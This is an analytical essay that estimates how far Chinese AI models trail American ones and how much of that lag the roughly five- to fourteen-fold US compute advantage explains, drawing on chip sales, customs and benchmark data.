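# How Much Compute Concentration Explains the Pace of Chinese AI Catch-Up with the United States

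## What AI compute is and what it could explain

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence models. American companies own or rent most of the world's supply. Chinese companies have much less, partly because the United States has restricted the sale of the best chips to China since 2022. Yet Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months and the advantage in compute at roughly seven to one.

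The sevenfold difference in compute may have caused the lead, but it could just as well have gone with a lead of three years or three weeks. Relating the two requires some knowledge of what the chips do and how people count them.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer converts the input into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results. It does this arithmetic many billions of times for every word it produces. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory next to these units, holds the weights and feeds them to the units. If the memory is too slow, the units sit idle much of the time. Fast links between chips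 let thousands of them work on a single model.

Labs use compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights a little at each step. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test whether a new method or data mixture works before researchers commit to a big run. Serving users, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer questions, write code and so on. All three uses draw on much the same chips, so a lab that wins a lot of customers may have less compute left for research.

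OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. A rough estimate of the compute used assumes that each chip did 100 trillion useful operations a second, about a third of the top speed of the Nvidia A100, the leading chip at the time, and that the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the duration gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The speed and duration are round assumptions, but the result is the right order of magnitude for a large training run of that time.

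### Counting chips of different kinds

One model of chip can do ten times the work of another, so a simple count of chips means little. The usual unit is instead the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, which makes them fast to multiply, and AI models tolerate the imprecision well. An A100 is a little under a third of an H100e, so the 25,000 chips behind GPT-4, if they were all A100s, amount to about 8,000 H100e.

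Some newer estimates use the B300-equivalent (B300e), which is based on Nvidia's faster B300 chip instead of the H100. The conversion rate between the two units depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B300 is worth about two and a half H100s. But the B300 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are coarser and faster to process, and the H100 has no such mode. When each chip is measured at its fastest, a B300 is worth about seven H100s. The choice of rate can therefore nearly triple a national total converted from B300e to H100e.

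A deeper problem with both units is that they measure a chip's arithmetic speed and leave out its memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within the American limits on arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its arithmetic speed at about 15 percent of that of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. But Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory, which matters more for serving users. A chatbot writes its answer in pieces of roughly a word, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again but do relatively little arithmetic. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for this work.

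The difference substantially changes estimates of China's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers obtained about 1.5 million H20s, or some 224,000 H100e by the arithmetic measure. If an H20 at least matches an H100 at serving users, the same chips can do the serving work of 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times as much. The H20's memory also helps in training. Labs now teach models to reason partly by having them write out many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, and writing out attempts is the same kind of work as serving users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticized American policy for letting chips of this type continue to reach China despite evidence that they enable new reasoning capabilities.

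The same problem affects comparisons of the most powerful chips. By the 8-bit measure, Nvidia's B200, which belongs to the Blackwell generation along with the B300, equals about 2.5 H100s. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, compared Blackwell chips with the H200 on different tasks. It estimated that Blackwell clusters had a 1.5-fold advantage in training, near parity in many kinds of serving, and up to a fivefold advantage in the kinds of serving that suit them best. It added that the advantage could grow as developers learn to use the low-precision formats.

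H100e figures also rely on the speeds that manufacturers advertise. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese-made chips always reach those speeds, and its tally includes chips that have burned out. H100e is still the only unit that covers nearly every chip, and it suits training better than serving. But a difference of 20 or 30 percent between two national totals is probably not meaningful.

### Whose compute it is

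How much AI compute a country has depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user, and published estimates use all three methods. If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents all its chips to a Chinese company, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

Compute can be counted by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts by location and reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. RAND refers to the chips that the United States owns. ChinaTalk counts by use, so its Chinese total includes both the chips inside China and those that Chinese companies use over the internet, and these remote chips make up more than a third of the total. Use is the right basis for explaining how good Chinese models are, because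 a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. Ownership still matters because an owner can stop renting out its chips, or a government can make it stop.

Some comparisons mix the bases. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, sets the compute installed in the United States against all the compute available to Chinese firms. That is place on one side and use on the other, so a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents could count for both. This is a defensible choice, but it yields a different ratio from a count by owner. It is one reason why the published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about five to about ten. (Another is loose rounding. RAND writes of "roughly 10 times more compute capacity," while its own chart gives the United States 77 percent and China 12, which is a little over six to one.)

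The American export controls have covered the same three bases in turn. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chips such as the A100 to China, with limits on arithmetic speed and on the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same arithmetic speed. A second package extended the controls to those chips from November 17, 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From the same date, companies headquartered in China needed a license wherever they were located, a requirement the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to repeat in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In 2025, according to the Hudson Institute, the Trump administration blocked the H20 in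 April, allowed it again in July and approved the stronger H200 in December. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January, with ceilings on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Since November 19, 2026, the controls have also covered use. Exporters now need a license for chips bound for data centers that rent significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

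### Two kinds of concentration

Compute can be concentrated in one country, and within a country it can be concentrated in a few labs. Labs train models with the chips they control, but people tend to mean concentration by country when they talk about the American advantage.

If one country spreads 100 units of compute evenly over ten labs and a rival splits 20 units evenly between two, the national ratio is five to one, but every lab has 10 units. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project is what counts, so China could make up ground by pooling its chips. Its figures are old, but they show that compute is divided among labs in both countries. Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and the Chinese lab DeepSeek barely 1 percent. On those figures, the gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals was at least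 as wide as the national gap, so the way Chinese compute was actually divided did not obviously help China.

A RAND commentary gives another reason why a national compute shortage need not show in a country's best model, by comparing compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products, sell them everywhere and try out new ones at the same time. The commentary adds that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. The GPT-4 example supports this argument, since its 8,000 H100e are a tiny part of a Chinese total that ChinaTalk puts in the millions. However, frontier training runs have grown a great deal since GPT-4, and a run's operation count excludes the experiments that come before it.

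### The question

How much of the lag between an American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it comes from the difference in compute? And how much of the change in that lag comes from changes in the compute difference?

The size of China's lag and how it changes over time are separate questions. If the lag holds steady at nine months, both sides are improving at the same pace. If it shrinks from nine months to six over a year, Chinese labs have covered fifteen months of American progress in twelve, a pace 25 percent faster. Compute might explain the size of the lag, the change in it, or both.

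Suppose, as a simplification, that capability depended only on compute and that every lab's compute doubled each year. A lab with half its rival's compute would reach each level of capability one year later, and a lab with a quarter would reach it two years later. These lags would change only if the ratios changed. The common observation that Chinese labs are "keeping pace" despite the export controls is therefore weak evidence against compute as the explanation, because a lab with a constant fraction of its rival's compute would also keep pace, at a fixed distance behind.

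Analysts who agree that the compute gap is large disagree about its effects. In spring 2025, RAND expected China to match American models within the year and argued that the compute advantage would let the United States deploy AI more widely. A year and a half later, Wang estimated that China was six to nine months behind, which suggests that parity did not arrive or did not last. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, expects compute to matter more for research itself as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. If so, China's lag could grow even if the compute ratio stayed constant.

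The most persuasive evidence for compute would be a lag that follows the compute ratio, widening some months after Chinese access to chips tightens and narrowing some months after it loosens, since labs need time to turn chips into a model. Rhodium Group projects a ratio for 2030 of anywhere from three to seventeen, depending on American policy and Chinese chip production. If compute is the main cause, a swing of that size should noticeably change the lag. The case would also be stronger if labs with more compute led those with less within each country, and if Chinese models trailed furthest in whatever takes the most compute to develop.

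The strongest evidence against the compute explanation would be a lag that stays the same while the compute ratio changes a lot. Equally good models from labs with very different numbers of chips would also count against it. So would a lag that closes soon after American labs publish a method or release a model, since that suggests imitation. Imitation also makes a steady lag harder to interpret, because a lab that learns mainly by copying stays a fairly constant distance behind the lab it copies, however many chips it has.

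The hardest part of estimating compute's share of the lag is separating it from capital and talent. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without export controls, a Chinese startup would need the money to buy chips. Talent also depends partly on compute. Wang notes that Chinese researchers move to America for access to compute as well as higher salaries, so some of the apparent US advantage in talent comes from its advantage in chips. Estimates of compute's share will be higher if they count the loss of those researchers as an effect of compute.

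## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Analysts measure the lag as the time between the first American model to reach a given test score and the first Chinese model to reach it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came out in March 2025 and scored 144.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark tests. DeepSeek's best model that May scored 141.8. On July 25 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, so a Chinese lab reached Gemini's level four months after Google.

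By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 146.8. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Beijing startup Moonshot AI all released new models between September and early December that scored between 144.6 and 145.3. More than seven months after o3's release, none had matched it. The lag in 2025 was therefore four months or more than seven, depending on which score the analyst picks. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the July version of Qwen3 is 141.9 to 148.4, so it could be level with DeepSeek's May model or ahead of o3.

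Most published figures give the age of the American model that the best Chinese model matches. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time until a Chinese model matches today's best American one. The two gaps would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on what both sides do next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese progress draws partly on American models and chips. If American labs slowed down, some of that progress might slow too, and the backward-looking gap doesn't show by how much.

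### Results on broad sets of tests

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to December 2025.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models since 2025. Its first report found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance and cost. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading American models.

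The eight-month lag that people cite for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from CAISI (2026), which tested the model in April and published the results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI and Epoch AI both combine benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and can place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American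 model in the test, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The next leading Chinese model trailed by less. Z.ai, another Beijing lab, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that the gap had narrowed somewhat. According to NDTV, it estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

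Other measures make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed," with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. The same article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

### Why the estimates disagree

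The Stanford figure comes from a leaderboard where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Top ratings on such leaderboards are around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. The American model would win about 56 out of 100 votes with that lead, by the usual chess formula.

Two models can differ greatly in ability even when voters prefer one by only 56 to 44. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini by the same margin, but the two are almost six points apart on the Epoch index. The best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the frontier by an average of eight points. Most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, which both models answer well, and then vote on tone and layout as much as on substance. Stanford's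 number is therefore compatible with a lag of several months.

Percentages have another problem. As a test becomes easy for every model, all the scores crowd toward the top, and the percentage gap shrinks even if the lag in months stays the same. CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how much depends on the test:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics for schools | 96% | 96% |
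| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in public code | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, not public | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Both models score so close to perfect on the school mathematics problems that the test can't distinguish between them. The gap is widest on the last three benchmarks, two of which use tasks that developers can't look up. A lab can tune a model to a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose, because the questions or close variants of them end up in its training data. But the gap is also wide on the hacking challenges, which come from a public website, so V4 Pro also seems to have been weaker at hard tasks in general.

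DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, against eight months in CAISI's tests of the same model. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out picking the unflattering ones afterward. But its weighting matters. Each of the five fields counts equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did worst, each had only one benchmark in this test. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science would find a shorter lag. CAISI also belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, so it helps that the British results are similar. UK AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow hacking tasks, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports. Those two models date from August and November 2025, five to eight months before V4 Pro. (Claude is the model family of Anthropic, OpenAI's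 main American rival.)

Chinese and American labs both inflate their scores. SPAR (2026) compared 194 scores that developers reported with independent tests of the same models and found that the developers' numbers were 5 percentage points higher on average. The difference between American and Chinese labs was not statistically significant. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the countries varied nearly fivefold with the choice of metric. The choice of tests probably distorts the comparison more than exaggerated results on any one test.

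The gap is wider on long tasks than on short ones. According to Clark, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, on 70 narrow hacking tests. When GLM-5.2 had to combine its skills in a complete attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. This is partly because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps in a row about 60 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will do so only about 22 percent of the time. A short test would barely show that two-point difference.

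The same pattern appears in coding. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard benchmarks. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 80 percent.

Mythos Preview also illustrates how unreleased models distort the measured lag. Anthropic launched it to a limited group of organizations on April 7, 2026, but scaling01 notes that its staff had been using a version since February 24. Dating the model by its first internal use would add six weeks to any lag measured against it. Chinese labs also have models in house before release, so only the difference between American and Chinese delays affects the true lag. Scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing at American labs might add another month to it. If American labs are increasingly holding back their best models, the lag between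 public releases could shrink while the true lag grows.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 set off the biggest argument about whether China had caught up. K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, which made it by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot announced it seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

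Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks," according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis supported that claim. It ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and scaling01 used it to calculate a lag of five to seven weeks.

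The choice of tests helped K3. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 covered images or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task by itself. None covered hacking or very long documents, and they included little hard mathematics. Scaling01 objects that the Artificial Analysis index also relies heavily on agentic tasks and short coding problems, and describes the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

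Scaling01 then estimated K3's score on the Epoch index at 155.5 from the results available at the time, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between American models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models, which smooths out the effect of individual release dates, gave a lag of about six months.

The forward-looking estimate was much longer, at 11 months, with a 90 percent range of roughly nine to 14. Mythos Preview scores about 161 by scaling01's conversion from Anthropic's own index, and the Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. Mythos was a big jump for the American side, but it didn't affect the backward-looking figure because K3 scored too far below it. The difference between the two estimates is a good reason not to assume that a five-month lag will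 take five months to close, although the forecast assumes that the Chinese trend continues, and trends from a handful of models are shaky.

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one benchmark, K3 had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was clearly better than earlier Chinese models. The institutes called the results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score rested on a single benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3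 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that training on American models' outputs might explain the uneven results.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also did very differently on different tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. But it had fallen from fourth place to 12th on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of October, when the company added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. It scored 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model remained in the top ten. 祁 (2026), an AI entrepreneur in China, considers the revision reasonable in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") because it may have exposed weaknesses that the older tests missed. If so, Chinese models appeared to catch up in the summer partly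 because the tests were easier.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The main estimates in months, in order of date:

| Period | Source | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best at each date | 7 on average |
| Most of 2025 | UK AISI, via NDTV | Leading open-weight models | 6–10 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
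| July 2026 | scaling01, on the Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| November 2026 | Wang, in Freedom Frequency | Chinese labs in general | 6–9 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

The lag has probably shrunk since 2023. SPAR found that the gap had narrowed substantially by March 2026, and the longest lag in Epoch AI's data, 14 months, probably dates from the early part of the series. But the change is smaller than some Chinese accounts suggest. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. In Epoch AI's data through 2025, the lag stayed between four and 14 months.

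It is less clear whether the gap has narrowed since early 2025. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June 2026, and UK AISI's range also fell. But open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, show no such improvement on the Epoch index. Epoch AI once put their average lag at three months and now puts it at four for the period since January 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the capability gap between the two countries had not changed much, and quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that it might be widening.

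Some of the movement in the table is due to timing. The lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. K3 was about five months behind at its release in mid-July. If no better Chinese model had followed, it would have been nine months behind by mid-November, even if Chinese labs had not slowed down. CAISI's and scaling01's figures describe new releases, while Wang's describes the general state of the race in November, and he gives no method. His estimate of six to nine months is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs have slowed down since the summer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), which warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, is also weak evidence of a slowdown.

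On broad tests, Chinese flagships released since early 2025 have mostly been four to eight months behind American models. Estimates of the gap vary between methods by as much as the gap has changed over that time. The revised Artificial Analysis index is the best evidence that American labs have pulled away again, but the older version used different tests, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the gap is new.

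## How much AI compute each country has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 percent to 15 percent, and estimates of US compute range from about 14 times China's down to five times. Most of the spread comes from what analysts count. Some count the data centers they can identify, some use sales or customs records, and some try to include all the compute Chinese companies can use, but each method misses different chips.

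### Listing known clusters

The most direct way to measure a country's AI compute is to list its AI clusters, which are groups of linked chips that can work on one task. Epoch AI compiles such a list from public reports and records each cluster's location, owner and chips. Companies often announce only a cluster's power supply, and in those cases the number of chips is a rough guess. For example, the cloud company Nebius plans a 300-megawatt data center in New Jersey. Epoch AI estimates that it will have 150,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which works out to 2 kilowatts per chip and about 380,000 H100e.

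In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power on the list and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one.

But the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total that spring. Its compilers still thought the national shares were broadly representative. That would require American and Chinese owners to be about equally open, which is doubtful because a Chinese company with smuggled chips has good reason to hide them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of the limited coverage and the secrecy about Chinese computing. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

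China's true share was not necessarily above 15 percent. If the list covers at most a fifth of the world's compute, it also leaves out most of America's. The methods with better coverage all give China a smaller share, whether they count the chips it owns or the chips it houses.

### Dividing up sales

The big chip designers report their revenue, so analysts can also start from the world total and divide it among the buyers. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so it gives each one a range of plausible values, samples from the ranges many times, and publishes the median result.

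China's legal purchases are easier to identify than most countries' because nearly all of Huawei's chips, and nearly all the chips Nvidia and AMD made to comply with the export controls, went to Chinese customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses the same data and attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022 to the main American cloud providers, about 14 times what Chinese companies had bought openly.

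The 5 percent figure left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's. Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on April 30, 2026. Counting them raises China's share to about 9 percent and lowers the American advantage to about nine to one, the ratio Parrack also uses. The world total doesn't change, because it already included these chips under other owners.

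The data still leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers and don't show where chips are or who rents them. They also count chips before they are in use, because a designer books the revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. When the world's stock more than triples in a year, a three-month delay means that only about three-quarters of the chips sold are in use. Such a delay affects both countries, so it distorts the totals more than the ratio.

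On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated its estimate of the world total by around a million H100e. That is nearly as much as all the compute Chinese companies had bought legally or from Huawei. The error didn't affect the figures for China, but it shows how small they are compared with the uncertainty about everyone else's.

### Following chips through customs

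Customs records show where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that combines the world's customs data with estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of about seven to one matches Wang's figure in Freedom Frequency.

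The method depends on honest and consistent paperwork. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who trusts the Chinese records would place over $3 billion more hardware in China than one who trusts the Malaysian records. The Chinese records seem to include chips that the Malaysian records omit, but neither would show a chip that entered China in a suitcase or under a false description. The analyst also has to convert the dollar values in trade records into numbers of chips, which is harder when prices differ between legal and illegal sales.

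### Adding up the Chinese total

ChinaTalk counted the Chinese supply piece by piece in April 2026. Because it lists every component in H100e, it's possible to see how 5, 10 and 14 percent can all describe the same country. The shares in this table use a world total of 20 million H100e:

| Chips added to the count | H100e | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 0.46 million | 0.46 million | 2% |
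| Huawei chips | 0.70 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 0.20 million | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1.03 million | 2.85 million | 14% |

The first two rows contain what Epoch AI counted when it first published its ownership data, and they come to 5.8 percent, close to its "just over 5 percent." The first four rows contain all the chips inside China. They come to 9 percent, or 10 percent with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, which matches the customs data. Rented chips account for the rest of the difference. (ChinaTalk describes its total as about an eighth of the world's compute, but 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.)

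The sources share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk took most of its legal-import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, along with the world total. The customs records are the most independent check, and they support the figure for chips inside China, but they don't cover rented chips.

The total compute that Chinese companies use also limits how large the American advantage can be. If Americans used every chip in the world that Chinese companies didn't, they would have about 17 million H100e, six times the Chinese total. If they used only the 16 million H100e that American cloud providers own, minus the million rented to Chinese companies, the ratio would be a little over five to one. So on ChinaTalk's numbers, the American advantage in compute used can't be as high as seven or nine to one.

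Those numbers depend heavily on the rented chips, which ChinaTalk calls "the mother of all uncertainties." No American cloud provider would tell ChinaTalk how much compute its Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is more cautious and only sets bounds, at 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper bound is what remains after subtracting American labs' share, so it assumes that Chinese companies rent nearly everything available. That would give them more than half of the world's compute, so the bound is best read as a sign of how little the public data rule out.

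(The 670,000 rented H100e have nothing to do with the 660,000 smuggled H100e, despite the similar size. The unit matters as well, since 670,000 B300e would be 1.7 million H100e in 8-bit arithmetic and about 4.7 million with each chip at its fastest.)

### Location and use at the end of 2026

A newer study, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan (Institute for Progress, December 2026), projects both countries' compute at the end of 2026. It projects that the United States will have about 11 times as much as China if chips are counted by location, and 8.1 times as much if they are counted by the home country of the companies that use them.

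The difference between the two ratios gives a rough estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose China houses 1 unit of compute, the United States houses 11, and American companies use 11 in total. For the ratio by use to be 8.1, Chinese companies must use 1.36 units, so they rent 0.36 abroad, just over a quarter of their total. But American companies also run large data centers in other countries. If that brings their total to 12.1 units, Chinese companies must use about 1.5 and rent a third of it. ChinaTalk's figure for the rented share is 36 percent, so the two studies imply similar shares even though their ratios differ.

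These are the main ratios:

| What is counted | Date | Source | American compute for each unit of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | Epoch AI | 5 |
| Chips owned, without smuggling | End of 2025 | Epoch AI | about 14 |
| Chips owned, with smuggling | End of 2025 | Epoch AI | about 9 |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by location | October 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 |
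| Chips used | April 2026 | ChinaTalk | 5 to 6 |
| All chips, by location | End of 2026, projected | Pilz and Khan | about 11 |
| All chips, by user's home country | End of 2026, projected | Pilz and Khan | 8.1 |

The two rows for use, which matter most for the capability lag, show the United States with five to eight times as much compute as China, although the rows are for different dates.

### Estimating compute from demand

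Another way to check China's total is to estimate how much compute its AI services would need. ChinaTalk had a second author do this without seeing the first author's result.

The author estimated that serving all Chinese AI users takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers who connect their software directly to a model are the largest group, at about 50,000. Government surveillance, military uses and industrial systems together account for 45,000, the figure the author is least confident in. The roughly 300 million casual users need only around 1,000.

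Chips that serve users are idle at night and between requests, so the author assumed that they work 55 percent of the time. At that rate, doing the work of 237,000 fully used chips takes about 431,000 installed chips. Training needs about 128,000 more. DeepSeek reported that its V3 training run took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, and the author increased this by half on the assumption that Chinese labs underreport. Extending that to all Chinese developers gives about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80 percent utilization supplies 2,336 hours, so supplying 298 million takes about 128,000 chips.

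Together these come to about 558,000 H100e, a fifth of the supply-side total. The estimate then assumes that only 20 percent of Chinese chips are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, waiting for installation, between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e.

So the match with the supply count depends on multiplying by five, and there is little evidence for that multiplier. If 25 percent of chips were in use, the total would be 2.2 million. The author's range of 10 to 30 percent gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

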